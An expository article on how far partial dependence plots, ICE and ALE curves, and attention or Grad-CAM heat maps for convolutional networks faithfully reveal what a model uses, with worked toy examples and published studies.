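# Partial dependence plots and attention maps for convolutional networks: how far they reveal what the model uses

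## What these explanations show and what faithfulness means

Partial dependence plots and attention maps are used to explain the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes as one input feature varies. An attention map is a heat map laid over an image, and its bright areas are supposed to mark the parts that a convolutional network (a kind of neural network long used for images) relied on. People use such methods because a trained network follows a rule set by training, not written by a programmer, and that rule consists of a great many numbers that nobody can simply read.

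In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to sort photographs into cats and dogs, after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. On new pictures with the same imbalance, the networks scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On pictures where the watermark was equally common for both animals, they scored 0.79. Networks trained on the even mixture scored 0.89 on both kinds of test pictures. So the networks trained on the imbalanced pictures had learned to use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A user who sees only the answer "dog" cannot tell whether the network used the animal or the watermark.

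### From pixels to a class score

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A *filter* is a small grid of learned weights that the network slides across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a formula for this operation, which amounts to

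$$h_k(r,s) = \sum_{m}\ \sum_{|u|\le R}\ \sum_{|v|\le R} g_k(u,v,m)\; x(r+u,\,s+v,\,m)$$

where $x$ is the input, $m$ runs over its colour channels, $g_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $R$ sets how far the filter reaches in each direction. $h_k(r,s)$ is the filter's response at row $r$ and column $s$. All the responses of one filter form a grid, its *feature map* or channel, and a layer has one for each filter. The weights do not depend on $r$ or $s$, so a filter responds to the same pattern wherever it lies in the picture. This also makes the arithmetic affordable. By the textbook's count, a layer that linked every pixel of a one-megapixel image to every cell of an equally large output would need $10^{12}$ weights, and a filter with a short reach needs a few hundred.

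The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, usually after negative values are set to zero. The *receptive field*, the region of the input image that can influence one cell of a feature map, grows with each layer. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists the sizes for a network of the VGG design. A cell in the first layer depends on a square 3 pixels wide, and a cell in the last convolutional layer on one 196 pixels wide. Neighbouring cells in that last layer are 16 pixels apart. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used the same layer to make heat maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, where it had 14 cells along each side, covering 224 pixels. Stretching this grid over the photograph makes each cell look like a 16-pixel patch, although its value may depend on parts of the image almost 100 pixels away.

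The mismatch is probably milder in practice than it looks from those numbers. Pixels near the middle of a receptive field reach the cell by many more paths than pixels at the edge, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The effective region, where pixels have substantial influence, widens only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field widens in proportion to that number. Their proof covers simplified networks, though, and they found that the effective region grows during training.

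At the end the network has to turn a stack of grids into one number per class. In the design that Zhou and colleagues used, *global average pooling* replaces each feature map of the last layer with the average of its cells. A *final linear layer* then multiplies each average by a weight that belongs to the class and adds up the results:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, F_k$$

$F_k$ is the pooled value of feature map $k$, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $S_c$ is the *class score*. A last step converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities. Their networks had 1,024 feature maps at this point and 1,000 classes, so each class score was a sum of 1,024 products. (Many older networks have several densely connected layers here instead, and Zhou and colleagues took those out.)

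Average pooling over the last feature maps discards position, so shuffling the cells of those maps does not change the class score. To show where the evidence for "dog" lay, a method must use the feature maps from before the averaging, as attention maps do.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

The user may be asking whether the watermark led the network to call this picture a dog, or whether the network relies on watermarks in general. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2023) uses the standard terms: a *local* explanation covers an individual prediction, and a *global* one covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

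A partial dependence plot is global. Each point on the curve averages the model's predictions over the dataset, with one feature set to a chosen value and the others left as observed, so the curve doesn't describe any single case. An attention map is local because it concerns one picture and one class. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph of a domed building for which the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

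The distinction between explaining a single prediction and explaining a whole model is not quite fixed. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the partial dependence curve of one data point before averaging, and researchers sometimes pool thousands of attention maps to describe a whole model. But the usual mistakes differ, since a partial dependence average can hide cases that move in opposite directions, while a few striking attention maps may not be typical of the network.

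Partial dependence plots and attention maps are both *post-hoc* methods, a term used in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019). Post-hoc methods explain a model that people cannot understand directly, whereas a *transparent* model is simple enough to need no separate explanation. Because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, it may not match what the model does.

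### Two things called attention

Researchers use the term "attention map" for two different objects, and *Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) describes both. One is a heat map, computed from a trained network, of the locations that mattered for a class score. Computing it does not change the prediction. The other is a set of weights used inside the network. A module gives each location a weight and multiplies the features there by it before the network makes its prediction. Jetley and colleagues built a module of this kind. Its weights over a layer add up to one, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum of features, so changing the weights can change the prediction. Jetley and colleagues call both these weights and the after-the-fact maps of Zhou and colleagues attention maps, and they compare the two.

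The term "attention map" is still used in both senses. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) study networks that identify people by voice. They use the term for the output of Grad-CAM, the best-known after-the-fact method, which weights a network's feature maps by their effect on the class score. They acknowledge that some practitioners reserve "attention" for networks with attention modules, but their own definition, by analogy with human attention, covers any network that selectively processes relevant information. They also hypothesize that the information a network selects is the information that influences its decision. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the label "attention" makes it easy to forget that it is only a hypothesis, because the label suggests that the map shows what the network attended to, which is disputed.

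An *attention map* is a heat map computed after training. An *attention module* is a trained part of the network that multiplies features by learned weights during prediction. *Attention weights* are the values the module produces, which authors often display as an explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it matches what the model uses to reach its output. Its *plausibility* is the degree to which it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two. They write about language models, but the distinction does not depend on language. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and believes that the accompanying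 explanation reflects how the program reached its prediction.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained networks to name ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests, bedrooms and corn fields, and pasted dogs into the training photographs. In one network's training data, only the bamboo forests contained a dog. That network recognised bamboo forests 97% of the time with the dog present and 78% with it removed, so it was partly using the dog. In another network's training data, every scene contained a dog, so the dog was useless for telling scenes apart. That network recognised bamboo forests 95% of the time with the dog and 93% without it, so it was using the background.

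Yang and Kim then drew heat maps for the whole series. Guided backpropagation, a method that traces the class score back to individual pixels, outlined the dog in every network, including the one for which the dog was no help in classification. A viewer would easily believe that map because it shows a crisp animal, which a person would look at first, but it misrepresents what the network uses. Grad-CAM did much better in this experiment, as its emphasis on the dog shrank when the dog became less useful. The experiment shows that a heat map can highlight the animal when the network relies on the background, but not that every method has this fault.

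How plausible a map seems also depends on what the viewer expects. Someone auditing the cat and dog networks for shortcuts will find a map that highlights the watermark very convincing. Clark and colleagues tested five heat-map methods, not including Grad-CAM, and all five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. Whether the watermark had been informative in training or merely present explained no more than 3% of the variation. An auditor who trusted these maps would have reported a shortcut in every network, though only some had one.

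Jacovi and Goldberg rule out judging faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human annotations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility this way, by overlap with what human annotators highlighted. The equivalent for images is to check how much of a heat map falls on the animal. A perfectly faithful map of Yang and Kim's network, which uses the background, would fail that check.

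Jacovi and Goldberg are just as wary of treating better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn which answers to trust and would do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. They also argue that the claim that a model is interpretable by design, including through attention modules, needs the same tests as any other claim.

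Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and compare an explanation with it. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They reason that an explanation simplifies the model and leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

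### Three meanings of "reveals reasoning"

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only a particular aspect of the model, so "reveals the model's reasoning" can mean different things. It may mean showing *which inputs matter*, for example that the dog score depends on the watermark but not on the carpet. It may mean showing *how the output changes with them*, such as how much the dog score rises when the watermark is added. Or it may mean showing *what the network computes from them*, including which filters respond to the watermark and how later layers combine their responses with those of filters that respond to ears and fur.

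An attention map is meant to show which inputs matter, while a partial dependence plot is meant to show how the output changes with an input. A steep curve in the plot is also some indirect evidence that the feature matters, but a method that succeeds at one of these tasks may not succeed at the other. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used noise to measure how strongly various classifiers depended on the object relative to its background, and found large differences between models. Yet the Grad-CAM maps for those models overlapped with the object to a similar extent on average. This may be partly because the study converted each map to black and white at a threshold before measuring the overlap, which discards gradations.

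A heat map can show which part of an image a classifier uses without showing what the classifier computes from it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example with two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". Three pixel-level heat-map methods highlighted the nose for both. The classifiers respond in opposite directions when the face changes, so they plainly use the nose differently, which the heat maps do not reveal. This is only one example, but it is hard to see how a better heat map would have helped.

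*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to networks that classify skin lesions and found one whose maps highlighted the dark corners of the image. The paper suggests that a map highlighting a clinically irrelevant area could serve as a warning to ignore the prediction. Highlighting on the lesion itself does not justify trusting the prediction, because the network may be responding to something there that has no clinical meaning.

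Making either tool more accurate would not close this gap, because the limit lies in the form of the explanation. An attention map holds one number per location and a partial dependence plot holds one number per feature value, so neither can represent an operation. Suppose one model computes $a(b+c)$ and another computes $ab+ac$. They take different steps but always give the same output, so their partial dependence plots are identical. Attention maps depend on the network's internals and might differ between two such models, but only in how bright each location is.

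Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They left open whether the assumption is sound. Anyone who accepts it has no reason to ask how a model computes its predictions as a separate question from what it predicts. But that question still matters to anyone who wants to know what a network will do on pictures unlike those tested so far, because two networks that agree on every available picture may disagree on the next one.

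To find out what a network computes, researchers have to look at its parts. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) collected the images that most excited each unit it studied in a scene-recognition network, then made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a small patch covered in a different place. The drop in the unit's response showed which part of the image had activated it, and human annotators then named what the unit was detecting. This method takes a lot of work for each unit and does not show how later layers use the unit's response.

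## How a partial dependence plot is made and read

Anyone who can give a model inputs and collect its predictions can draw a partial dependence plot without looking inside the model. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the plots to interpret models built from many small decision trees, and noted that they would also work for neural networks and any other "black box". The plots suit data in a table, where each row is a case and each column is a feature with its own meaning. Researchers often try them on a record of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., which has columns such as hour, month and temperature.

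### Overwriting a column

Let $f$ be the model's prediction, $x_1$ the feature of interest and $x_{\text{rest}}$ all the other features. Friedman's definition of the partial dependence of $f$ on $x_1$, at a chosen value $v$, is

$$PD(v) = E_{X_{\text{rest}}}\big[f(v, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

The average runs over the values that the other features take across the whole dataset, whatever value of $x_1$ came with them. With $n$ rows of data, the estimate is

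$$\widehat{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,\text{rest}})$$

where $x_{i,\text{rest}}$ stands for the other features of row $i$. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, a description of a software package for these plots, spells out the procedure. Choose a grid of values for $x_1$. Copy the data and overwrite the entire $x_1$ column with one grid value, then have the model predict every row of the copy and average the predictions. Do this for each grid value and plot the averages.

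The model $f = x_1 x_2$, with four rows of data, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), is small enough to work by hand. Overwriting $x_1$ with 2 in every row gives (2,0), (2,1), (2,2) and (2,3). The predictions for these rows are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and their average, 3, is the partial dependence at $v = 2$. Over the grid 0, 1, 2, 3 the curve is 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, a straight line whose slope is the average of $x_2$. Computing the curve takes 16 predictions, 12 of them for combinations such as (3,0) that do not occur in the data.

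Computing the curve with $K$ grid values and $n$ rows takes $K \times n$ predictions. Greenwell's house-price example has 506 rows and 446 distinct values for the average number of rooms, so using every observed value would take 225,676 predictions. A coarser grid gives a reasonable curve with far fewer predictions. Friedman also gave a shortcut for decision trees that needs no pass over the data. It follows the branch that $v$ falls in at a split on $x_1$, but at a split on any other feature it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way.

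The same procedure works for two features at once. Each pair of grid values overwrites two columns, and the result is a surface or a contour map. This takes $K^2 \times n$ predictions. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) reports that, on the bicycle data with 100 grid values per feature, a plot for one feature took about 5 seconds on a laptop and a plot for two took about 8 minutes. There is no good way to draw the result for more than two features, so the plots can't show what the model does with three features jointly.

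### The curves behind the average

Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE curves in 2015. These are the curves for individual rows, before averaging. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few such curves for randomly chosen rows to see how much they varied. In the example, the four ICE curves are straight lines with slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their average, the partial dependence curve, has slope 1.5, which matches none of them.

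Friedman considered the partial dependence curve, which is the average of the ICE curves, a complete description of how the prediction varies with a feature $x_1$ in two cases. In the first, the model adds a function of $x_1$ to a function of the other features, so all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height. In the second, the model multiplies two such functions, as in $x_1 x_2$, so the curves differ only in scale.

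In the multiplicative case, the plot can mislead because the scale can be negative for some rows. If we subtract 1.5 from every value in the example, so that both features average zero, and keep the model $f = x_1 x_2$, the ICE slopes become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These average to zero, so the partial dependence plot is a flat line even though $x_1$ affects the prediction for every row. A flat partial dependence plot is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a feature, until someone has checked the ICE curves. A curve that is not flat is better evidence that the model does use the feature, because the average changes only if some individual predictions change.

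*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from real data, plotting predicted bicycle rentals against the hour of the day. The ICE curves for working days and days off have different shapes, and the partial dependence curve averages them into a daily pattern that represents neither kind of day well.

### Averages that stay near the data

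Averaging only over rows whose own $x_1$ is close to $v$ avoids combinations like (3,0). Apley and Zhu call the result a *marginal plot*, though some software uses that name for partial dependence. In the example, each value of $x_1$ occurs in only one row, so the marginal plot shows the predictions for the four rows, 0, 1, 4 and 9.

Friedman considered this conditional average but preferred not to use it, because it also picks up apparent effects that come only from the association between features. A more extreme example is the model $f = x_2$, which doesn't use $x_1$ at all. On the same four rows, the marginal plot for $x_1$ still rises through 0, 1, 2, 3, because rows with a large $x_1$ also have a large $x_2$. The partial dependence plot is correctly flat. A marginal plot can therefore show a strong effect for a feature that the model never uses, which is a serious defect by the standard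 of faithfulness.

Apley and Zhu designed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) to stay near the data without this defect. The idea is to average changes in the prediction and not the predictions themselves. For a smooth model, they define

$$ALE(v) = \int_{z_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(z, X_{\text{rest}})\ \Big|\ X_1 = z\right] dz \;-\; c$$

The derivative is the effect of a tiny change in $x_1$. The expectation averages this effect over rows whose actual $x_1$ is near $z$, and the integral adds up these averages from $z_0$, near the bottom of the feature's range, to $v$. The constant $c$ only shifts the curve vertically so that its average over the data is zero.

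In practice nobody needs the derivative. One cuts the range of $x_1$ into bins with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, usually so that each bin holds about the same number of rows. For each row in a bin, the model predicts twice, with $x_1$ moved to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and the difference is that row's local effect. Before centring, the estimate is

$$\widehat{ALE}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bin } k} \Big[f(z_k, x_{i,\text{rest}}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\text{rest}})\Big]$$

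where $n_k$ is the number of rows in bin $k$ and $k(v)$ is the bin that contains $v$. Both predictions in a pair use the same row, so whatever $x_2$ contributes by itself cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For the model $f = x_2$ every difference is zero, and the ALE curve is flat.

For $f = x_1 x_2$, let the bins end at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the lowest edge just below 0, so that each bin holds one row. The row (0,0) contributes nothing, because its $x_2$ is zero. The row (1,1) contributes $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$. The row (2,2) contributes $4 - 2 = 2$, and (3,3) contributes $9 - 6 = 3$. The running totals are 0, 1, 3 and 6.

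| Value of $x_1$ | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | ALE before centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 6 |

ALE needed 8 predictions here instead of 16. It needs $2n$ for one feature, however many bins there are, so partial dependence with 50 grid values needs 25 times as many. ALE still uses some combinations that are not in the data, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,3), but each is only one bin away from a real row. The bins in this example are very coarse. With many rows along the same diagonal and narrow bins, the ALE curve would approach $v^2/2$, which is 0, 0.5, 2 and 4.5 at the four values.

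### Which curve to believe

All the columns of the table are calculated correctly from one model and one dataset, but they measure different things. Partial dependence is the average prediction if every row had $x_1 = v$ and kept its other features. The marginal plot is the average prediction for the rows that do have $x_1$ near $v$. ALE adds up the effects of small changes in $x_1$, measuring each change on rows whose $x_1$ is already close to the values involved. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for a single row changes as $x_1$ varies.

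Neither curve is *the* effect of $x_1$, because $x_1$ has no single effect in a product. Raising it by one unit adds 0 to the prediction for one row and 3 for another, so any single curve depends on how one weights the rows. Partial dependence weights them all equally at every value of $x_1$. ALE lets the weights follow the data, using rows with small $x_2$ at the low end and rows with large $x_2$ at the high end, so its curve bends upward. The bend comes from the model and the data together, and no ICE curve in this example has it.

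Apley and Zhu discuss this case for two normally distributed features with mean zero and correlation $\rho$. Partial dependence is then zero everywhere, while ALE is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. They see an argument for the ALE curve when $\rho$ is large, because it shows that the local effect changes sign. But they call the debate "largely academic", since with such a strong interaction nobody should read a single-feature curve alone. They seem right, and as the inventors of ALE they concede here that their curve is not automatically the better one.

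They also warn that an ALE curve rising by 6 between 0 and 3 does not mean that the prediction for any given row would rise by 6 if $x_1$ went from 0 to 3 while $x_2$ stayed fixed. In the example, the four predictions would rise by 0, 3, 6 and 9. Each piece of the curve comes from different rows, and the pieces are joined for display. To see what the model would do with a particular case, a reader has to look at that case's ICE curve.

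### Measuring and separating interactions

The trouble with the single curves comes from *interaction*: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Friedman and Popescu proposed a measure of it in 2008, the H-statistic, which Herbinger and colleagues give as

$$H_1^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big(f^c(x_i) - PD_1^c(x_{i,1}) - PD_{\text{rest}}^c(x_{i,\text{rest}})\big)^2}{\sum_i f^c(x_i)^2}$$

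Here $PD_1$ is the partial dependence on $x_1$, $PD_{\text{rest}}$ is the partial dependence on all the other features jointly, and the superscript $c$ means the average has been subtracted. If $x_1$ does not interact with any other feature, the two partial dependences add up to the prediction, and $H_1^2$ is zero. Otherwise, $H_1^2$ is the share of the variation in the predictions that their sum does not account for.

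For the four-row example, the centred predictions are −3.5, −2.5, 0.5 and 5.5, and the two partial dependence curves sum to −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. The differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so $H_1^2 = 4/49$, or about 0.08. The model is a pure product, but this value suggests only a small interaction. If the data held all 16 combinations of the two features, $H_1^2$ would be about 0.22. If the original rows were shifted so that both features averaged zero, it would be exactly 1, because both partial dependence curves would be flat and explain none of the variation in the predictions.

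The H-statistic for the same formula, $x_1 x_2$, can be anything from 0.08 to 1 depending on the data. Herbinger and colleagues remark that it is unclear which values count as high or low, and given this range, probably no general threshold could exist. The H-statistic is more useful for ranking the features of one model on one dataset. Because it is built from partial dependence, it also relies on predictions for combinations of feature values that are not in the data.

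When a feature interacts with another, its effect differs between rows. ICE curves show this difference, but with thousands of overlapping lines it's hard to see which other feature is responsible. Herbinger and colleagues therefore draw *regional* effect plots. Their algorithm, GADGET, divides the data into groups within which the ICE curves are as similar as possible, then draws a separate partial dependence curve for each group.

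The method first centres each ICE curve on its own average, so that two rows whose predictions differ only by a constant have the same curve. At each grid value, it squares the distance between each centred curve and their mean, then adds up the squares over the grid. It tries every possible cut on every candidate feature and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total in the two resulting groups. It can repeat this within each group, as a decision tree does.

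In the four-row example, the total before any cut is 25. Cutting between $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ reduces it to 5, while cutting off only the first or last row reduces it to 10. GADGET would therefore cut in the middle and draw two lines, with slopes of 0.5 and 2.5. These are still averages, but each is much closer to its own rows than the overall slope of 1.5 was. More cuts would bring the total to zero, with one row in each group, but that would reproduce the ICE plot, so the user has to decide how many groups are still readable.

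On the bicycle data, separating working days from days off gives two clearly different hourly curves. Herbinger and colleagues also trained a network on simulated data in which one feature had opposite effects in two halves of the data. That feature's partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but GADGET found where to split the data. The user chooses which features GADGET may split on, and if the feature responsible for the interaction is not among them, the groups will stay mixed.

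Splitting the data does not always prevent extrapolation, which means evaluating a model on input combinations unlike any in its data. After the split on $x_2$, the procedure still evaluates the row (3,3) at $x_1 = 0$. Herbinger and colleagues designed GADGET to work with ALE curves too, partly for this reason.

### The dispute over correlated features

The 12 unseen combinations did no harm in the toy example because the formula $x_1 x_2$ is the whole model and holds everywhere. Training data constrains a trained model only near that data, and elsewhere the predictions depend on how that type of model extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that partial dependence and ICE plots can therefore be highly misleading when features are correlated. In their example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and a method that varies one without regard to the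 other evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, can go wrong on combinations of features that are missing from its training data. Suppose the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ rises and falls with it. The two features are nearly interchangeable in the training data, so some trees split on one and some on the other. If a point has a large $x_1$ and a small $x_2$, the trees that split on $x_1$ return an average from the top end of the data, while those that split on $x_2$ return one from the bottom end. The forest's prediction falls somewhere between, so it changes with $x_2$ even though the outcome depends only on $x_1$. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions far from the training data vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

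Hooker and Mentch stress that this damage requires both correlated features and a flexible model, and that a linear model gives sensible plots even when its features are strongly correlated. But the combination is common, and flexible models are the ones people most need explained.

Whether this objection holds depends on whether the plot is meant to describe the model or the process that generated the data. In the forest example, the outcome in the world does not depend on $x_2$, but the forest's predictions do, and the partial dependence plot correctly shows that they do. If a clerical error put a pregnant man in the data, the model would still give him a prediction, and its behaviour on such inputs is as much a part of the model as its behaviour on ordinary ones. Hooker and Mentch judge the plots against the process that generated the data. That is the right test for a scientist studying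 that process, and the plot fails it, but a plot that showed no dependence on $x_2$ would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the forest computes.

Friedman's reason for rejecting the conditional average also supports partial dependence. Averaging over the whole dataset keeps the effects of other features out of the curve. If the model multiplies a function of the plotted feature by a function of the others, partial dependence can recover the first function up to scale, even when the features are correlated, while ALE generally cannot. Apley and Zhu acknowledge this difference but doubt whether recovering that function is desirable.

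Still, the reply is only a partial defense of the plot. A partial dependence curve is an average that gives each made-up combination the same weight as a real row, and in the toy example three quarters of the weight lies on inputs that do not occur. The curve can therefore be a poor description of how the model treats real cases, even if every prediction in the average correctly shows the model's output. An auditor concerned about unusual inputs has reason to examine the predictions for made-up combinations, but would do better to examine them separately.

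Apley and Zhu trained a small neural network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals, then plotted its predictions against the "feeling" temperature, which accounts for humidity and wind. The partial dependence curve keeps rising even beyond 40°C, but the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve peaks at about 26°C and then falls. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, since few people want to cycle when it is very hot.

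Plausibility alone doesn't show which curve is more faithful to the network. Both are calculated correctly from its predictions. The partial dependence curve is high at 40°C because the network predicts many rentals, on average, when someone sets the feeling temperature to 40°C in every row, including January nights, and leaves the ordinary temperature unchanged. The better argument for ALE is that such rows are unrealistic. In the hours that were actually hot, the network's predictions fell as the feeling temperature rose, and those are the conditions in which people would use the network.

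As precautions, Greenwell recommends adding tick marks along the axis to show where the data lie and, for two-feature plots, hiding the area outside the outline of the data. Tick marks show only the values of a single feature, so they can miss unrealistic combinations. In the four-row example, they would stand at 0, 1, 2 and 3, exactly at the grid values, even though some combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrealistic. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve as a solid line only over the range that is realistic for that row, but estimating which combinations are realistic is difficult with many features. They also caution against averaging only the solid parts, because this could attribute changes due to $x_2$ to $x_1$. In the example, the solid part of each curve is a single point, and averaging those points gives the marginal plot.

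Hooker and Mentch point out that methods which look only at tiny changes around real cases can miss a sharp threshold in a gap between those cases. ALE is less likely than a plain derivative to miss such a threshold, because its bins cover the feature's whole range and a jump inside a bin shows up in the difference between the model's predictions at the bin's edges. But ALE will not show a threshold that occurs only at combinations of feature values far from any row of the data.

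### From curves to importance scores

When a model has many features, people often want to rank them before looking at any curves. The usual score, *permutation importance*, measures how much worse the model's predictions become when one column is shuffled at random. Like overwriting the column, shuffling pairs values of $x_1$ with rows where they don't belong, so the same dispute applies. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) calls such methods flawed because of extrapolation errors. Its remedies include a restricted way of constructing ALE plots.

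Hooker and Mentch recommend other remedies, such as shuffling a feature only among values that fit the rest of the row, or leaving it out and retraining the model. On the bicycle data, temperature was important by permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling it, probably because the feeling temperature carries almost the same information. This result is useful for choosing which data to collect, but we can't learn much from it about whether the original forest used the temperature, because the retrained forest is a different model.

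Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, similarly object that scores that respect the correlations between features avoid extrapolation but can make a feature look unimportant merely because another resembles it. They consider this as bad as extrapolation. They also want a score that can be computed without retraining, since the aim is to explain the existing model. In their view, a badly fitted model will produce misleading scores, but the model is then at fault, not the score. This is close to the defence of partial dependence, although they still list avoiding extrapolation among the properties of a good score.

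Their own score builds on ALE. An ALE plot averages the local effects in each bin before adding them up, so effects in opposite directions can cancel. The new score adds up individual effects along many paths through the data, which gives a collection of curves for each feature, and takes the variance of that collection. A feature that raises the prediction for some rows and lowers it for others can therefore still score high. They also score the feature's average effect alone, and a large gap between the two scores points to strong interactions. A feature that does not appear in the model gets a score of zero.

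They also want a feature's score to depend only on its own term when the model adds up a separate term for each feature. They contrast this with scores that must sum to the total variance of the predictions. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the two features almost always move in opposite directions. The predictions hardly vary, so with almost no variance to divide, both features would score near zero although the model uses both. The error would matter most if someone later controlled the two features separately, because the predictions would then start to move.

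Zhu and Apley report that their rankings resemble those of the usual scores when correlations are mild, are more reliable when correlations are strong, and take much less computation. They were testing their own method, and "more reliable" depends on which ranking they accept as correct. A single score per feature also does not show the direction or shape of an effect, so it can help someone choose which curves to draw but cannot replace the curves.

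## Partial dependence when the input is an image

Overwriting a column works because the column means the same thing in every row, as temperature does in January and in July. The same procedure can be run on a single pixel value in a set of photographs. The resulting curve would be correct but almost always useless, because the pixel at a given position can show different things in different photographs.

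### Why a single pixel makes a poor axis

The pixel in row 100 and column 100 may lie on a dog's nose in one photograph and on the carpet in the next. A partial dependence curve for that pixel averages over whatever it shows in each photograph, although brightening a nose and brightening a carpet may affect the dog score quite differently. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so changing only one puts a speck in a smooth patch, which is extrapolation again. Because the speck is so small, the score will usually hardly change, and the curve would then be nearly flat even for a pixel on the object the network relies on.

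There would also be far too many curves to read. A colour photograph 224 pixels on each side holds 150,528 numbers, and each would need its own curve. With 10 grid values and 1,000 photographs, computing them all would take about 1.5 billion predictions.

The underlying reason, according to Reuter, Thielmann and Saefken (2024) in *Neural Additive Image Model*, is that no dimension of pixel space has a meaning of its own. *Causality–Δ* (2026), a study of image generators, makes a similar point about causal questions and uses a classifier to turn each generated image into attribute scores before looking for relations.

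Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, describe a Google program that draws partial dependence plots for a single case or a whole dataset. The program doesn't draw them for images, but a user can swap in a different image and see the new score. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, also draw a curve for each feature of a table but use heat maps for convolutional networks. They object that existing heat maps don't show a functional relationship between pixel values and predictions. That is true, but such a relationship would be of little use for single pixels.

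A useful curve needs an edit that changes something with a meaning, such as the size of the dog or the length of someone's hair. Let $e(x, v)$ be the picture $x$ after an edit that sets the chosen property to $v$. The estimate of partial dependence becomes

$$\widehat{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(e(x_i, v)\big)$$

To set a feature to a chosen value in a table, $e$ overwrites a column, but for an image someone has to design $e$. How well the partial dependence curve describes the classifier then depends on how $e$ changes the rest of the image.

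### A table alongside the picture

Some networks take both an image and a row of a table as input. Reuter and colleagues, for example, predict the price of an Airbnb rental from the host's profile photo and columns such as the number of bedrooms. The standard procedure works unchanged on the bedrooms column, with each photo left as it is, and produces an ordinary partial dependence curve.

Their own model makes even the averaging unnecessary. Leaving out interactions and an optional rescaling of the output, it has the form

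$$f = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + f_{\text{img}}(z)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a small network that takes only one column, and $z$ is a code, a list of numbers that a convolutional network computes from the photo. Since the terms simply add up, the partial dependence on $x_j$ is $f_j$ plus a constant, however strongly the photo and the columns are correlated. Adding the photo raised the share of price variation that the model explained in Cape Town from 41% to 48%.

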